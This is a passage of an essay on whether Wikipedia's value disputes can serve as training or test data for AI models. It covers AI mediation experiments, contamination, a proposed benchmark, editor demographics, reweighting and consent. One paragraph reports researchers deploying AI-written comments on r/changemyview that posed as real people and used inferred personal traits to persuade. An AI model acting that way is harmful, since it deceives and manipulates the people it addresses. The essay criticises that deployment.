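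Trading is less promising for disputes about values. A mediator could offer Ana "in captivity" in the dolphin article if Ben gets "in its care" in an article about another park. Neither editor would have a reason to think the result was right, and readers would get two inconsistent articles. So although the ability to arrange trades most clearly separated the AI from the human mediators, it may be of little use to an editor arguing about fairness.

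### The Habermas Machine

The best evidence about models mediating between people with different values comes from Google DeepMind, where Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a system that writes a statement for a group to endorse (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people would come to agree if they deliberated rationally under ideal conditions. They tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain, usually in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

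A discussion goes like this:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model writes many possible group statements based on those opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the statements.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the winners.
5. People rank these statements themselves, then privately criticise the one that comes top.
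6. The system writes new statements that take account of the criticisms, and people vote again.

The simulated election uses a ranked-choice method in which similar statements don't split the vote. Suppose the candidates in the dolphin dispute were "in captivity", "held in captivity" and "in its care". If each editor had one vote, the four who prefer "captivity" might divide evenly between the first two and leave a three-way tie. With full rankings, the method also counts that all four prefer either "captivity" version to "in its care".

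To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups the mediator and offered them a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. This advantage was real but small, and the human mediators weren't professionals, nor did the groups get to criticise and improve their statements. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer or better at including the minority's view.

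People also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, but it didn't rise in groups that only read each other's opinions. It also seemed to rise when people preferred the human mediator's statement, so the increase may be due more to the procedure than to the machine.

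The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. In an analysis of the wording, minority opinions had 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements, equal to the minority's share of the group, and 36 per cent after the round of criticism. People's own positions still shifted towards the majority more often than away from it.

These disputes were at least partly about values, although people can disagree about the voting age because they disagree about how mature 16-year-olds are. They were also milder than many disputes on Wikipedia. The researchers chose questions that were unlikely to provoke offensive comments, the participants never spoke to each other directly, and nothing depended on the result. When a representative group of 200 people discussed nine national issues, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39 to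 51 per cent, but opinions on Brexit, probably the most entrenched of the nine, didn't change.

### Is agreement the right goal?

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment, but several writers have questioned its aim. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics and argues that AI should support the human relationships that democracy depends on. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with real deliberation. On Volpe's reading, even Habermas didn't think people should deliberate to reach a consensus.

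Tessler and colleagues have a reasonable answer, which is that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and people may endorse it because it does so fairly. Such a statement would come close to meeting Wikipedia's neutrality policy. But people may also endorse a statement because it is vague, and their votes don't show which reason they had.

This goal poses a further problem for Wikipedia, because the machine gives weight to the participants' opinions, while due weight depends on reliable sources. If all six editors of the dolphin article wrongly believed that the animals could swim out to sea at will, the machine could write a false statement that pleased them all. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't check facts, and that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement.

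The goal also depends on how the system combines people's preferences. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, describes an earlier version that tried several methods. One gave everyone equal weight, and another counted only the person who liked the statement least. Suppose four editors rate "in captivity" 7 out of 7 and two rate it 2, while all six rate "The park keeps twelve dolphins" 5. The averages are 5.3 and 5, so the first method picks "in captivity". The lowest ratings are 2 and 5, so the second picks the plainer sentence. But people can exploit ratings by exaggerating how much they dislike an option, which is one reason the team switched to rankings.

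Neither method is neutral between Ana and Ben, because whoever builds the mediator has to decide how much weight to give a majority, which is itself a question about values.

### What the models have already read

A model tested on old Wikipedia disputes has probably been trained on many of the talk pages where they took place, so it can get the right answer from memory. Researchers call this contamination. The Habermas Machine experiment largely avoids it because its participants wrote new opinions.

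Keeping talk pages out of the training data wouldn't fully solve the problem. The winning side's wording usually ends up in the article, so training a model on "Anti-abortion movements" exposes it to the outcome of the argument over the title. A model with web access can also look up the result.

Contamination matters most when a model has to predict an outcome. It matters less for VAL-Bench, which has no answers to memorise. The risk for Wiki-Talkie falls between the two. Its threads come from a copy of Wikipedia made in October 2025, so newer models may have been trained on all of them, and Fucci and colleagues don't list this among their study's limitations. The overlap in wording was too low for the models to have been reciting many of the real comments, but they might still have memorised how some of the disputes turned out.

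Familiarity can matter a great deal: with Shao's renamed cards, the share of reasoning groups that agreed on the correct answer fell from 84 to 25 per cent, though some of that drop may be because the new rule sounded less natural. Researchers can't disguise a dispute about values in the same way. They can rename the marine park, but replacing the dolphins with inanimate things would remove the moral concern about captivity.

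That leaves the few disputes that began after a model's training data ends. Im's collection has about 600 formally closed RfCs per year, so if one in ten is about values, there are about 60 such disputes a year. A score based on 60 disputes has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points either way.

Old disputes can still help to measure how much a model has memorised. Researchers could give the same old and new disputes to people who haven't seen them before and compare:

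Memory effect = (model's old score − model's new score) − (people's old score − people's new score)

If a model scores 85 on old disputes and 70 on new ones, it may have memorised some of the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. If people score 75 on the same old disputes and 70 on the new ones, the new ones are a little harder. That difference accounts for 5 points of the model's 15-point drop, and the other 10 are probably due to memorisation.

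### A test built from real threads

A better test would start from real arguments, include people who care about them, and not treat the recorded result as the right answer. Researchers could prepare the material like this:

1. Collect disputes that began after the training data of every tested model ends. Include long threads with many editors, and search RfC pages as well as article talk pages.
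2. Have three experienced editors decide separately whether each dispute is about facts, sources, rules or values. Keep a dispute as a values case if at least two of them think people would still disagree after settling everything else, and record any dissent.
3. Cut each thread off before anyone announces a decision. Save the article and its sources as they stood at that moment, and turn off web search.

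To test a model as a participant, researchers would have it write a comment for each side of the dispute. Editors who hold each view would compare the model's comment for their side with a real one of similar length, without knowing which was which. Other editors would check every factual claim against the sources.

Someone would then reply to the model. Half of the replies would give a good reason to change position, for example that most of Carla's ten sources had copied the same press release. The rest would repeat an earlier complaint more forcefully, as Ana did. The score would be the percentage of good reasons the model gives way to, minus the percentage of repetitions it gives way to. A model that always or never gives way would score zero, while one that gave way to 80 per cent of the good reasons and 10 per cent of the repetitions would score 70. This would detect both the easy agreement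 that Shao found on the logic puzzle and the stubbornness in the ethics discussion.

Testing mediators requires live disputants, because the editors in an archived thread can't react to a suggestion. Researchers would recruit people who really disagree about the issue and have them continue the thread from where it stopped. They would use a private copy, which avoids the question of whether models may post on Wikipedia. Some groups would have a model as mediator, some an experienced volunteer from Wikipedia's dispute resolution noticeboard, and some no mediator. The volunteers would be a tougher comparison than the human mediators in the jersey and Habermas Machine experiments, who were ordinary participants assigned the role.

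Afterwards, each side would rate how accurately the mediator had described its view, and the mediator's score would be the lower of the two sides' averages. Editors who hadn't taken part would check whether any agreed wording followed the sources and the neutrality policy. A month later, the researchers would ask the disputants whether they still accepted that wording. If a group didn't agree, the mediator would get credit for a description of the remaining disagreement that both sides accepted, so that the scoring wouldn't reward pushing people into a hollow compromise.

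With only 60 suitable disputes a year, several groups would have to argue about each one. Six groups per dispute for each of the three kinds of mediation would make 1,080 groups, or about 6,500 people if each group had six members. Tessler and colleagues recruited 5,734 people. Groups arguing about the same dispute would probably tend to get similar results, so even this test might miss a small difference between a model and a good human mediator.

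## Whose judgements the archive contains

A developer who trains or grades a model on Wikipedia's disputes is letting the people who argued there set the standard. Nobody chose them to represent anyone else, and few people have any influence on a recorded result:

- Most of the public never edits Wikipedia.
- Most editors never join a dispute.
- Many people who join a dispute leave before it ends.
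- Some of the people who stay lose.

In the dolphin dispute, the outcome label records what four editors wanted and one closer decided. The marine park's keepers took no part. Their absence doesn't matter for Carla's count of the sources that say "captivity", which is right or wrong no matter who did it. But the editors also disagreed about whether the word is fair to the park, and six keepers would probably have reached a different answer.

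### Who edits

The Wikimedia Foundation surveys active editors every two years. In the 2024 survey, 80 per cent identified as men, 14 per cent as women and 5 per cent as gender diverse, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025). Respondents could choose more than one category. Women made up slightly more of the editors in the United States, at 16 to 18 per cent. Race and ethnicity there were also far from the national figures:

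| Group | US population | US editors |
|---|---|---|
| White | 71% | 80.3% |
| Black or African American | 14.2% | 3% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 19.5% | 3.2% |

Wiki Education is a nonprofit that recruits students to edit, so it has a reason to stress the gaps, but the editor figures come from the Foundation. Steinsson (2023) notes in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* that editors also come disproportionately from the richer countries of the Global North, and that about one in four mainly edits the English edition.

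The Foundation sent out its next survey on 16 April 2026 but had posted no results by June, according to *Community Insights 2026*, a Wikimedia Phabricator page where Foundation staff track the work. A staff member says there that editors' social characteristics don't change much from year to year, so the 2024 figures are probably still about right.

But the survey counts people, and a few people do most of the editing. About 0.08 per cent of editors have made 1,000 or more edits, and they account for 61 per cent of all edits, according to *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (2026). In Wikipedia's medical articles, about two-thirds of editors made a single edit and over 90 per cent made five or fewer (*Teams without teams*, 2026). If the busiest editors differ from the rest in age, politics or anything else, a survey of editors in general gives a poor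 picture of who wrote the text.

### Who argues

Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, traced where people edited on the English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. They left out bots and anonymous editors, and calculated what share of each month's active editors used each kind of page:

| Kind of page | Share of active editors at its peak | Share in June 2025 |
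|---|---|---|
| Article talk pages | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Governance pages, such as policies and RfCs | 9.7% | 3.5% |
| Discussion of governance pages | 7% | 0.8% |

Of every 1,000 people who edited that June, about 92 edited an article's talk page and only eight joined a discussion attached to a policy or project page. The figure of 92 overstates how many were in disputes, since editors also use talk pages to report broken links or ask for photographs.

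Reeves and colleagues measured how unevenly editors share the work with the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for income:

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² × average x)

Here x is the number of edits each person made, n is the number of people, and the sum covers every ordered pair of people. G is 0 if everyone makes the same number of edits and approaches 1 if one person makes them all. For example, if one editor makes 91 edits and nine others make one each, the sum is 1,620, the average is 10, and G is 0.81. Since 2005, Wikipedia's monthly coefficient has stayed close to that example, at around 0.8, for articles, talk pages and governance pages, and at around 0.7 for governance discussions.

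Editors have also become more specialised since 2020, moving less often between articles, talk pages and governance pages in one sitting. The people who decide how to interpret a rule may increasingly not be the people who write the articles it applies to.

Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who join value disputes in particular. They presumably care more about the subject than most editors do, or have more patience for arguing. Either trait would make them a poor sample of opinion, though it wouldn't make their judgement worse.

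### Who stays

Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) report in *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* that an editor on the English Wikipedia has a 47 per cent chance of leaving after the first contribution and a 0.7 per cent chance after the hundredth. They examined 57 million comments on user talk pages, where editors write to each other, in six language editions. Editors at every stage of their careers were more likely to leave after a toxic comment.

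To measure the short-term effect, Smirnov and colleagues matched each editor who had received a toxic comment with someone equally active who had received an ordinary one. They counted the days on which each person edited in the 100 days before and after the comment, then compared the changes:

Effect = (after toxic − before toxic) − (after ordinary − before ordinary)

Receiving a toxic comment reduced an editor's activity on the English Wikipedia by 1.2 days on average. The reduction was 1.9 days on the French Wikipedia and 0.3 on the Italian. The averages are small because many editors carried on as before while others stopped for good.

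The comparison may exaggerate the harm done by abusive messages. People who receive one have often just been in a fight over an edit, and losing it could be why they leave. Matching people by activity doesn't rule that out. But the cause hardly matters to a developer using the archive, because the arguments of those who left are missing from every later dispute either way.

People also drop out of individual discussions. On Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, Koutsiana and colleagues found that a quarter of participants posted once or twice and then left, and that 62 per cent of controversial discussions reached no consensus. They suspect that these departures contribute to the lack of consensus, because someone who has left can't defend an argument or accept someone else's.

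*Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012) reports that a few editors who hardly ever change their minds dominate disputes on Wikipedia's talk pages. People who arrive later rarely join that core. They mostly address the dominant editors instead of each other, and often sound angrier than the regulars. The study is old, and these findings are based partly on the researchers' impressions from reading threads. If the findings still hold, a model that imitates talk pages will learn mostly from the people least open to persuasion.

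### Whose view prevails

The outcome of a dispute also changes who takes part in later ones. Steinsson argues that this is how the English Wikipedia changed its approach to fringe ideas. He followed 63 articles over the years and found that early versions often lent credence to pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, while later ones debunked them. The neutrality policy was ambiguous enough to support either approach. Editors who opposed fringe content won the earliest big disputes. Their opponents became discouraged and left, or other editors forced them out, so the winners met less resistance when they applied their reading of the policy.

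A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 editors favour each side of a question. After every dispute, 5 per cent of the winning side and 10 per cent of the losing side give up editing, and the same side keeps winning. The numbers remaining after ten disputes are:

Winners: 100 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60

Losers: 100 × 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 35

The even split has become a 63 per cent majority, although nobody has changed their mind. A model trained on the later disputes would treat that majority as the community's considered view.

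Editors seem to change less than articles do. *Mind Your POV* (2018) compares how editors wrote before and after someone corrected their work for neutrality. After the correction, they used four of ten kinds of biased language, such as strongly subjective words, slightly less. Their use of the other six didn't change significantly. Experienced editors responded no differently from new ones. Neutral articles therefore seem to depend heavily on the right mix of editors, and less on each editor learning to write neutrally.

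Whether it is bad that editors leave after losing disputes depends on what they were arguing for. If they wanted an article to say that a quack remedy works, their departure made the encyclopedia more reliable and the remaining record better to train on. But Steinsson also lists conservatism among the positions that the losing side tended to support or treat leniently. A person can hold conservative values without believing anything false, and an outcome label doesn't distinguish an editor who left after losing an argument about homeopathy from one who left after losing an argument about abortion.

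Long experience doesn't guarantee that an editor's changes will survive. *Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025), which covers more than 150 language editions, finds that a small group of editors dominates each of the genres studied. These active editors get reverted less often than occasional editors on science and cooking, but more often on conspiracy theories and controversial subjects. They keep returning to disputes, so they have more chances to lose as well as to win.

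The case for using the archive assumes that the editors it records are entitled to set the standard. They have a good claim to do so on how to apply Wikipedia's rules, because they wrote the rules and have practised applying them. Their claim is weaker on what is fair to a marine park or a political movement, because they are a small group of volunteers, mostly men, who happened to keep editing.

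### Every language edition is its own community

Even "Wikipedia's editors" is too broad a description of whose judgements a developer would be using, because each language edition has its own editors, articles and interpretation of neutrality. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* counts 126 editions, out of more than 300, with a formal page on neutral point of view (NPOV). Some communities have many newspapers and journals in their own language, while others have few. Since due weight depends on what reliable sources publish, two communities could apply the same rule honestly and still give a minority view very different amounts of space.

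The kind of editors who win disputes can also differ between editions. Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules as the English edition, but Steinsson describes it as lending credence to anti-LGBT rhetoric and false history. This is good evidence that the rules alone didn't produce the English result. A developer who trained a model on the Croatian archive in that period would have trained it on the judgement of whoever had won there.

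Combining the editions wouldn't produce a neutral average. As with the five articles on bullfighting, the editors of each edition settled the matter among themselves, and editors of the Spanish edition never had to agree with editors of the English one. An average weighted by the number of discussions would also mostly reproduce the English edition's view, because so much of the material is in English.

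Models already treat neutrality differently in different languages. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers then calculated where the neutral passages fell between that model's passages in favour and against. The differences due to language were about five times as large as those due to the choice of model, and all 11 models showed a similar pattern.

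This doesn't show that the models learned their idea of neutrality from each language's Wikipedia. Amayuelas and colleagues found no link beyond chance between the pattern and known cultural differences. All the models received the same translated prompts, so some of the pattern may come from the translations. And 88 per cent of the variation was between differently worded prompts on the same topic in the same language. Still, a developer who tests a model's neutrality only in English can't assume the result holds in Spanish.

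### Does Wikipedia lean to the left?

Critics have long accused the English Wikipedia of a liberal slant, and there is some evidence for one. In a 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, David Rozado examined the emotional tone of words near politicians' names. According to a summary by Vlahos and colleagues, he found a mild to moderate tendency to associate public figures on the right with more negative words than those on the left. Yang and Colavizza found a moderate liberal lean in the news media that Wikipedia articles cite.

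The size of the lean is hard to judge from either method, because measures of tone can't easily distinguish a biased sentence from a neutral one about something bad. "The senator was convicted of fraud" contains negative words but may be a fair summary. If politicians on one side had more scandals in a given period, accurate articles about them would look biased.

The source study started with 29 million citations, but an outside rating of political leaning existed for only 16.6 per cent of them. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* points out that citations may lean liberal because editors prefer liberal newspapers, or because the newspapers they consider reliable already lean that way. The first would be a fault in the editing, while the second follows from the policy. A critic can reasonably reply that editors also decide which newspapers count as reliable.

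Editing also seems to reduce slant. The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu searched Wikipedia articles on US politics for phrases that one American party uses much more than the other. They found that slant declined steadily over Wikipedia's first ten years, especially as editors created new articles that filled gaps. In later work comparing Wikipedia with *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, they found that articles became more moderate as people revised them. Slanted articles attract editors with opposing views, while the most biased contributors tend to drop out. But in their 2012 study, 60 per cent of the articles on US politics contained none of the phrases, so the method couldn't detect any slant in those articles.

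Shi and colleagues found that politically mixed groups of editors have more constructive debates and produce better articles than groups who agree with each other. This was true of social and scientific subjects as well as political ones. They surveyed editors to check their politics, but only 118 of the 500 invited replied. That is a small sample, and people willing to discuss their politics with a researcher may be unusually easy to work with. Even so, developers can use the finding to choose training data, because a dispute in which people with opposed politics agreed on wording is probably a better example than one in which everyone started on the same side.

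Those disputes are hard to find because most editors use pseudonyms and don't state their politics. Researchers can see which party's politicians an editor writes about, but this is only weakly related to the editor's own views. Some editors display their politics on their user pages, but they differ a lot from editors in general.

### The Grokipedia comparison

Elon Musk has called Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and an extension of "legacy media propaganda". In October 2025 his company xAI launched Grokipedia as a more neutral alternative. Vlahos and colleagues had four models judge both encyclopedias' articles on politicians. On average, the models rated 29.7 per cent of Wikipedia's articles and 39 per cent of Grokipedia's as biased in either direction.

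The figure of 29.7 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the share of Wikipedia articles that are biased, because some judges were much stricter than others. DeepSeek's model put the share at about 10 per cent and Claude at about 65. The ranking is more trustworthy, because even the judgements of Grok, which wrote Grokipedia, agreed with it.

The researchers also used expert ratings of each politician's party to see who benefited:

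| Politician's party | Effect on Wikipedia rating | Effect on Grokipedia rating |
|---|---|---|
| Economically further right | no clear effect | +0.221 |
| More supportive of LGBT equality | +0.077 | −0.095 |
| More open to immigration | +0.036 | no clear effect |

Each number is the change in a rating, on the judges' scale from −2 to +2, when the party's score rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between parties. A positive number means more favourable treatment. So Wikipedia's articles favour socially liberal politicians, but only slightly. The party scores and the identity of the judge together explain 6 per cent of the variation in Wikipedia's ratings and 22 per cent in Grokipedia's.

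The main reason for caution is that nearly all large models have trained on Wikipedia, so the judges may apply Wikipedia's standard of neutrality and may rate an article as neutral because it resembles Wikipedia. Taking the definition of neutrality out of the prompt changed few ratings, but it can't undo what the models learned in training. Party scores are also an imperfect guide to individuals, and articles on politicians get extra scrutiny that articles on abortion or bullfighting may not.

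### Arguments over bias in 2025 and 2026

The fiercest recent disputes have been about Israel and Palestine. In January 2025 the Arbitration Committee concluded its fifth case on the subject and banned eight editors, from both sides, from editing about it. It also created a restriction that it can impose on other editors, limiting edits about the conflict to a third of their total. Wikipedia already barred anyone with fewer than 500 edits, or an account less than 30 days old, from editing these articles or voting in RfCs about them.

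These measures were meant to stop misconduct, such as creating fake accounts to win votes, and they may well have worked. They also changed whose judgements the archive contains. More than nine in ten of the people who have ever edited a medical article made five edits or fewer there, so a threshold of 500 edits must exclude nearly everyone who has ever edited. A developer who compares an RfC on Gaza, where the threshold applies, with one on bullfighting, where it doesn't, is therefore comparing the judgements of different groups of editors.

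Outside pressure grew during the year. In March the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, accused at least 30 editors of working together to slant articles against Israel. The Wikimedia Foundation responded that the League's data didn't support its conclusions. In August the Republican leaders of a committee in the US House of Representatives began investigating organised efforts to manipulate Wikipedia and asked the Foundation for documents. Jimmy Wales's objection to the article on the Gaza genocide followed in November.

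The Foundation insists on neutrality but intervenes directly in editing only in rare cases involving the law or people's safety. Wikimedia Research's *Research Report N° 13* (2025) calls NPOV a "core and non-negotiable" policy and acknowledges that editors have little rigorous research to help them apply it to contentious subjects. The Foundation's researchers have been drafting a method for assessing neutrality across languages. They also argue that having a strong point of view doesn't in itself violate the policy, since editors with opposing views can correct each other.

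That defence holds only where the opponents are still present. Shi and colleagues' findings support it for mixed groups, but Steinsson's account of people leaving suggests that a group doesn't necessarily stay mixed. The arbitration committee found misconduct by particular people but didn't rule on which way the articles lean, so the case can't settle the matter. To show a lean, critics would have to compare the articles with the full range of reliable sources on the conflict, and agree with Wikipedia's editors on what that range is. Much of their dispute is about which sources belong in it.

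### Counting some people more than others

If an archive contains too few people from some group, a developer can give the ones it does contain more weight. Suppose 90 per cent of the editors in an archive belong to group A, of whom 30 per cent favour a proposal. The other 10 per cent belong to group B, of whom 70 per cent favour it. Overall support in the archive is:

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%

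If the developer gives the two groups equal weight, support rises to:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%

The developer does this by multiplying each person's vote by the group's target share divided by its actual share. Each member of group A counts as 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56 of a vote, and each member of group B counts as 0.5 / 0.1, or 5 votes. The weighting alone turns a clear defeat into a tie.

Choosing the target is itself a value judgement. Equal weights make sense for men and women, who each make up about half of the public. They make less sense for a group that is a tenth of the public, unless the proposal affects that group far more than anyone else, as a law on wheelchair access might.

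Reweighting also makes the result less reliable, because it depends heavily on a few people. Statisticians calculate how many equally weighted people would give the same precision:

Effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With 100 editors, 90 from group A and 10 from group B, this comes to 36, so the developer loses the equivalent of 64 people's opinions by correcting the balance. If the archive had only one editor from group B, that person would determine half of the result. If it had none, the weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, and no calculation could recover what the missing people think.

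Having untypical members is a worse problem than having few, because nothing in the data reveals it. Suppose that 70 per cent of group B in the general public favour the proposal, but those who favoured it most strongly gave up on Wikipedia after losing earlier disputes. Among the members of group B who still edit, only 40 per cent are in favour. The archive then shows 31 per cent support, and reweighting raises that only to 35 per cent:

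0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 40% = 35%

The true figure with equal weights is still 50 per cent. The developer would think the problem was fixed, though the correction had closed only about a fifth of the gap. Steinsson's evidence gives good reason to expect this, because many of the people who left had disagreed with the majority.

Reweighting judgements by editors' gender or politics may not correct for who chooses to edit. Women who have stayed on Wikipedia for ten years, for example, may have more in common with the men they edit with than with women who have never wanted to edit. Developers usually can't reweight this way anyway, because they don't know these things about most editors. Guessing from what people write about would be unreliable and intrusive.

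Recruiting new people solves part of this problem. Among the students in Wiki Education's programmes in 2024, 58 per cent were women and 14.9 per cent were Black. The organisation doesn't assume that students represent the groups they belong to, and points out that being female doesn't make anyone an expert on feminism. Many of its students also edit as a class assignment, and few are likely to stay through a long argument about an article's title. For a training set, a developer might do better to pay a varied group of people to judge old disputes, and keep their judgements as soft labels alongside the recorded result.

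### Favouring agreement between opponents

Community Notes, the social network X's system of user-written notes, takes a different approach to a lopsided crowd. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. The system doesn't ask anyone about their politics. It infers who usually disagrees from how they have rated other notes, using a formula that predicts each rating:

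Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the average rating across all notes and raters.
- iᵤ shows how generous this rater generally is.
- fᵤ is the rater's position on the main division between raters, such as left and right.
- fₙ is the note's position on that same division.
- iₙ is whatever approval the note has left once the formula has accounted for everything else.

A computer adjusts all these numbers until the predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible. The product fᵤ × fₙ is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, so it accounts for approval due to shared politics. X judges the note by iₙ, and in the basic version of the system a note needs an iₙ of about 0.4 to be shown.

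Suppose 80 raters are on one side, with fᵤ = 1, and 20 are on the other, with fᵤ = −1. The average μ is 0.3 and everyone is equally generous, so iᵤ is zero. Two notes get these ratings:

| | Approval among the 80 | Approval among the 20 | Overall approval | fₙ | iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Note 2 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

Note 1 would win a simple vote, but Note 2 scores higher under the formula, which attributes the larger side's enthusiasm for Note 1 to its politics. The real system also penalises large values, which keeps a note's score down until enough people have rated it.

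On Wikipedia, this rule would protect a minority of editors from losing every time merely because they are outnumbered. Neither a majority vote nor an outcome label provides that protection.

The best-known weakness of Community Notes is that most proposed notes never win enough support to appear, and those that do can take many hours. On the most divisive subjects, the two sides may not agree on any note, so readers get none where they might need one most. Wikipedia, by contrast, has to choose a title for its article on abortion politics even when its editors disagree.

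The formula also measures agreement rather than truth. If one side rejects a well-supported statement about vaccines, the formula will score the statement as partisan, even though an article following NPOV would state it plainly. The rule therefore suits disputes about fairness better than disputes about facts, and somebody has to separate the two before applying it.

People can also game the formula. A coordinated group could rate dozens of unimportant notes the way their opponents would, so that the system places them on the other side, and then approve the note they care about. Their approval would make the note appear to have support from both sides.

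The basic version also models only one main division. If that division is between the American left and right, a note that both sides like can still be unfair to Catalans or deaf people, whose disagreement does not follow that division. If there are few such raters, the formula will treat their objections as noise.

The rule would also be hard to use on Wikipedia's archive in practice, because its formula needs many judgements from the same person to estimate that person's position, and most editors barely take part. Deletion discussions contain enough repeat voters, but a division among them might only separate people who like to keep articles from people who like to delete them. In disputes about values, the editors with a long enough record would mostly be those who stay and argue for years, so the formula would measure agreement between rival groups of regulars.

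## Permission, community authority and AI-written comments

Wikipedia's editors were writing to each other about an encyclopedia, and hardly any of them meant to set a standard for chatbots. A developer who wants to use their arguments that way needs the legal right to copy the text, and Wikipedia's licence deals only with that right. The developer should also consider what the editors expected, and needs a reason why a community's decisions should guide people outside it.

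### What the licence covers

Editors publish their articles and talk-page comments under CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence. It lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even for profit, if they credit the writers and release any adaptation on the same terms. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) rely on this licence in the ethics statement of *TSM-BENCH*, a test of programs that detect AI-written text.

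If a trained model counts as an adaptation, its developer might have to release it under the same licence. Lawyers haven't settled whether it does. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, the copyright status of models trained on copyrighted material "is not yet fully understood".

The licence also covers copyright but not privacy. An article about dolphins reveals little about the people who wrote it, but a talk-page archive can show what someone argued about for fifteen years and how they behaved when they were angry. Fucci and colleagues used editors' profiles and old comments to make models imitate particular people, and the licence allows this just as it allows copying an article. Removing usernames helps only a little, because anyone can search for a comment's exact words to find who wrote it. Removing them is also hard to reconcile with the duty to give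 credit.

### What people expected

Some communities have written down what they expect from researchers. *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Reddit forums r/AskHistorians and r/changemyview have published guidelines on copying their data and protecting members' privacy. Wikipedia's information page warns that the site is "not a testing ground" for developing language models, but this applies to experiments on the live site and doesn't rule out training a model on old arguments.

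The r/changemyview guidelines matter because researchers have experimented on the forum without its members' consent. In April 2025 its moderators revealed that a team from the University of Zurich had spent months posting AI-written comments there. The accounts posed as people, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. To make the replies more persuasive, the researchers also used a model to guess members' age, gender and politics from their past posts.

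The members' posts were public, so the researchers needed nobody's permission to read them. But members had come to argue with other people, and the forum's rules barred undisclosed AI comments. Deception was most of what the researchers did wrong, and training on an archive doesn't involve it. But they also guessed members' private traits from their old posts, and a developer could easily do the same with Wikipedia's archive.

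Zent and colleagues took more care. Although their paper uses invented examples set on r/changemyview, they asked the moderators to review their plans before they began and didn't quote any members.

### Communities as partners

Zent and colleagues argue that developers should work with online communities instead of just collecting data from them. They object to the usual ways of gathering people's preferences because paid raters judge answers that don't affect them, developers often ask the raters only once, and averaging conflicting answers can produce a result that no group wants. Community members, by contrast, have a stake in their community, revise its rules over time, and already have ways to make decisions when they disagree.

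One of the proposal's three parts is to use a community's written rules as a stand-in for consulting its members. For example, researchers building a model to judge arguments on r/changemyview could start from the forum's guide to arguing well, so that members don't have to explain the basics. Zent and colleagues accept that not all such rules are made democratically and that most will be too vague for many research purposes. They think rules can still be legitimate if members can contest them or trust the people who look after them.

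Another part is to treat members' discussions in their usual setting as feedback. Zent and colleagues imagine this happening at Project Sidewalk, where volunteers identify obstacles for people with disabilities in street photographs. A model rates how serious each obstacle is, and some volunteers keep changing its ratings for uneven pavements. When the researchers ask why, they learn that people's ratings depend on which mobility aids they have used. The researchers then consider giving each obstacle several ratings.

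The last part is to watch how a community's understanding of its own standards changes, as it did when Dutch editors rewrote their scale for grading articles. Suppose a model is bad at predicting which replies will change people's minds on r/changemyview. The model may be biased, the forum's guide may be out of date, or good arguers may be adapting to their audience in ways the guide doesn't mention. The researchers show members examples, and the members work out which explanation is right and update the guide. A developer who had only the archive would have to guess why the model scored poorly.

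These scenarios are hypothetical. The real cases that Zent and colleagues cite include Wikibench and the Dutch grading scale, which are about the quality of edits and articles, not moral questions. So the paper makes a good argument for asking members what their disagreements mean, but it has no experiment showing that models trained this way handle disputes about values better.

Zent and colleagues also discuss several objections:

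- Online communities may be too small a niche to matter. They reply that Wikipedia and Stack Exchange supplied about 6.5 per cent of the text used to train Meta's first Llama model.
- Working with a community doesn't make it fair. They largely concede this, since discussion can amplify organisers and the most active members while leaving out people who only read.
- Researchers may use talk of partnership as an excuse not to pay people. They mostly agree with this worry and say that participation is work. They suggest that researchers can also compensate a community by improving its guides and other shared resources.

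They also insist that a community must have "the power to decline". Wikipedia's editors don't really have that power, because the licence lets a developer download the whole archive without asking. A developer who wants a partnership with them has to give them that power voluntarily.

### Where a community's authority ends

Wikipedia's editors can decide that the dolphin article should say "in captivity" because they run the encyclopedia and the people who edit it agree to follow its rules. But a parent who asks a chatbot whether to take the children to the marine park hasn't agreed to those rules. On this view, a community has authority only over its own members, and a developer who builds the community's decisions into a general chatbot imposes them on outsiders.

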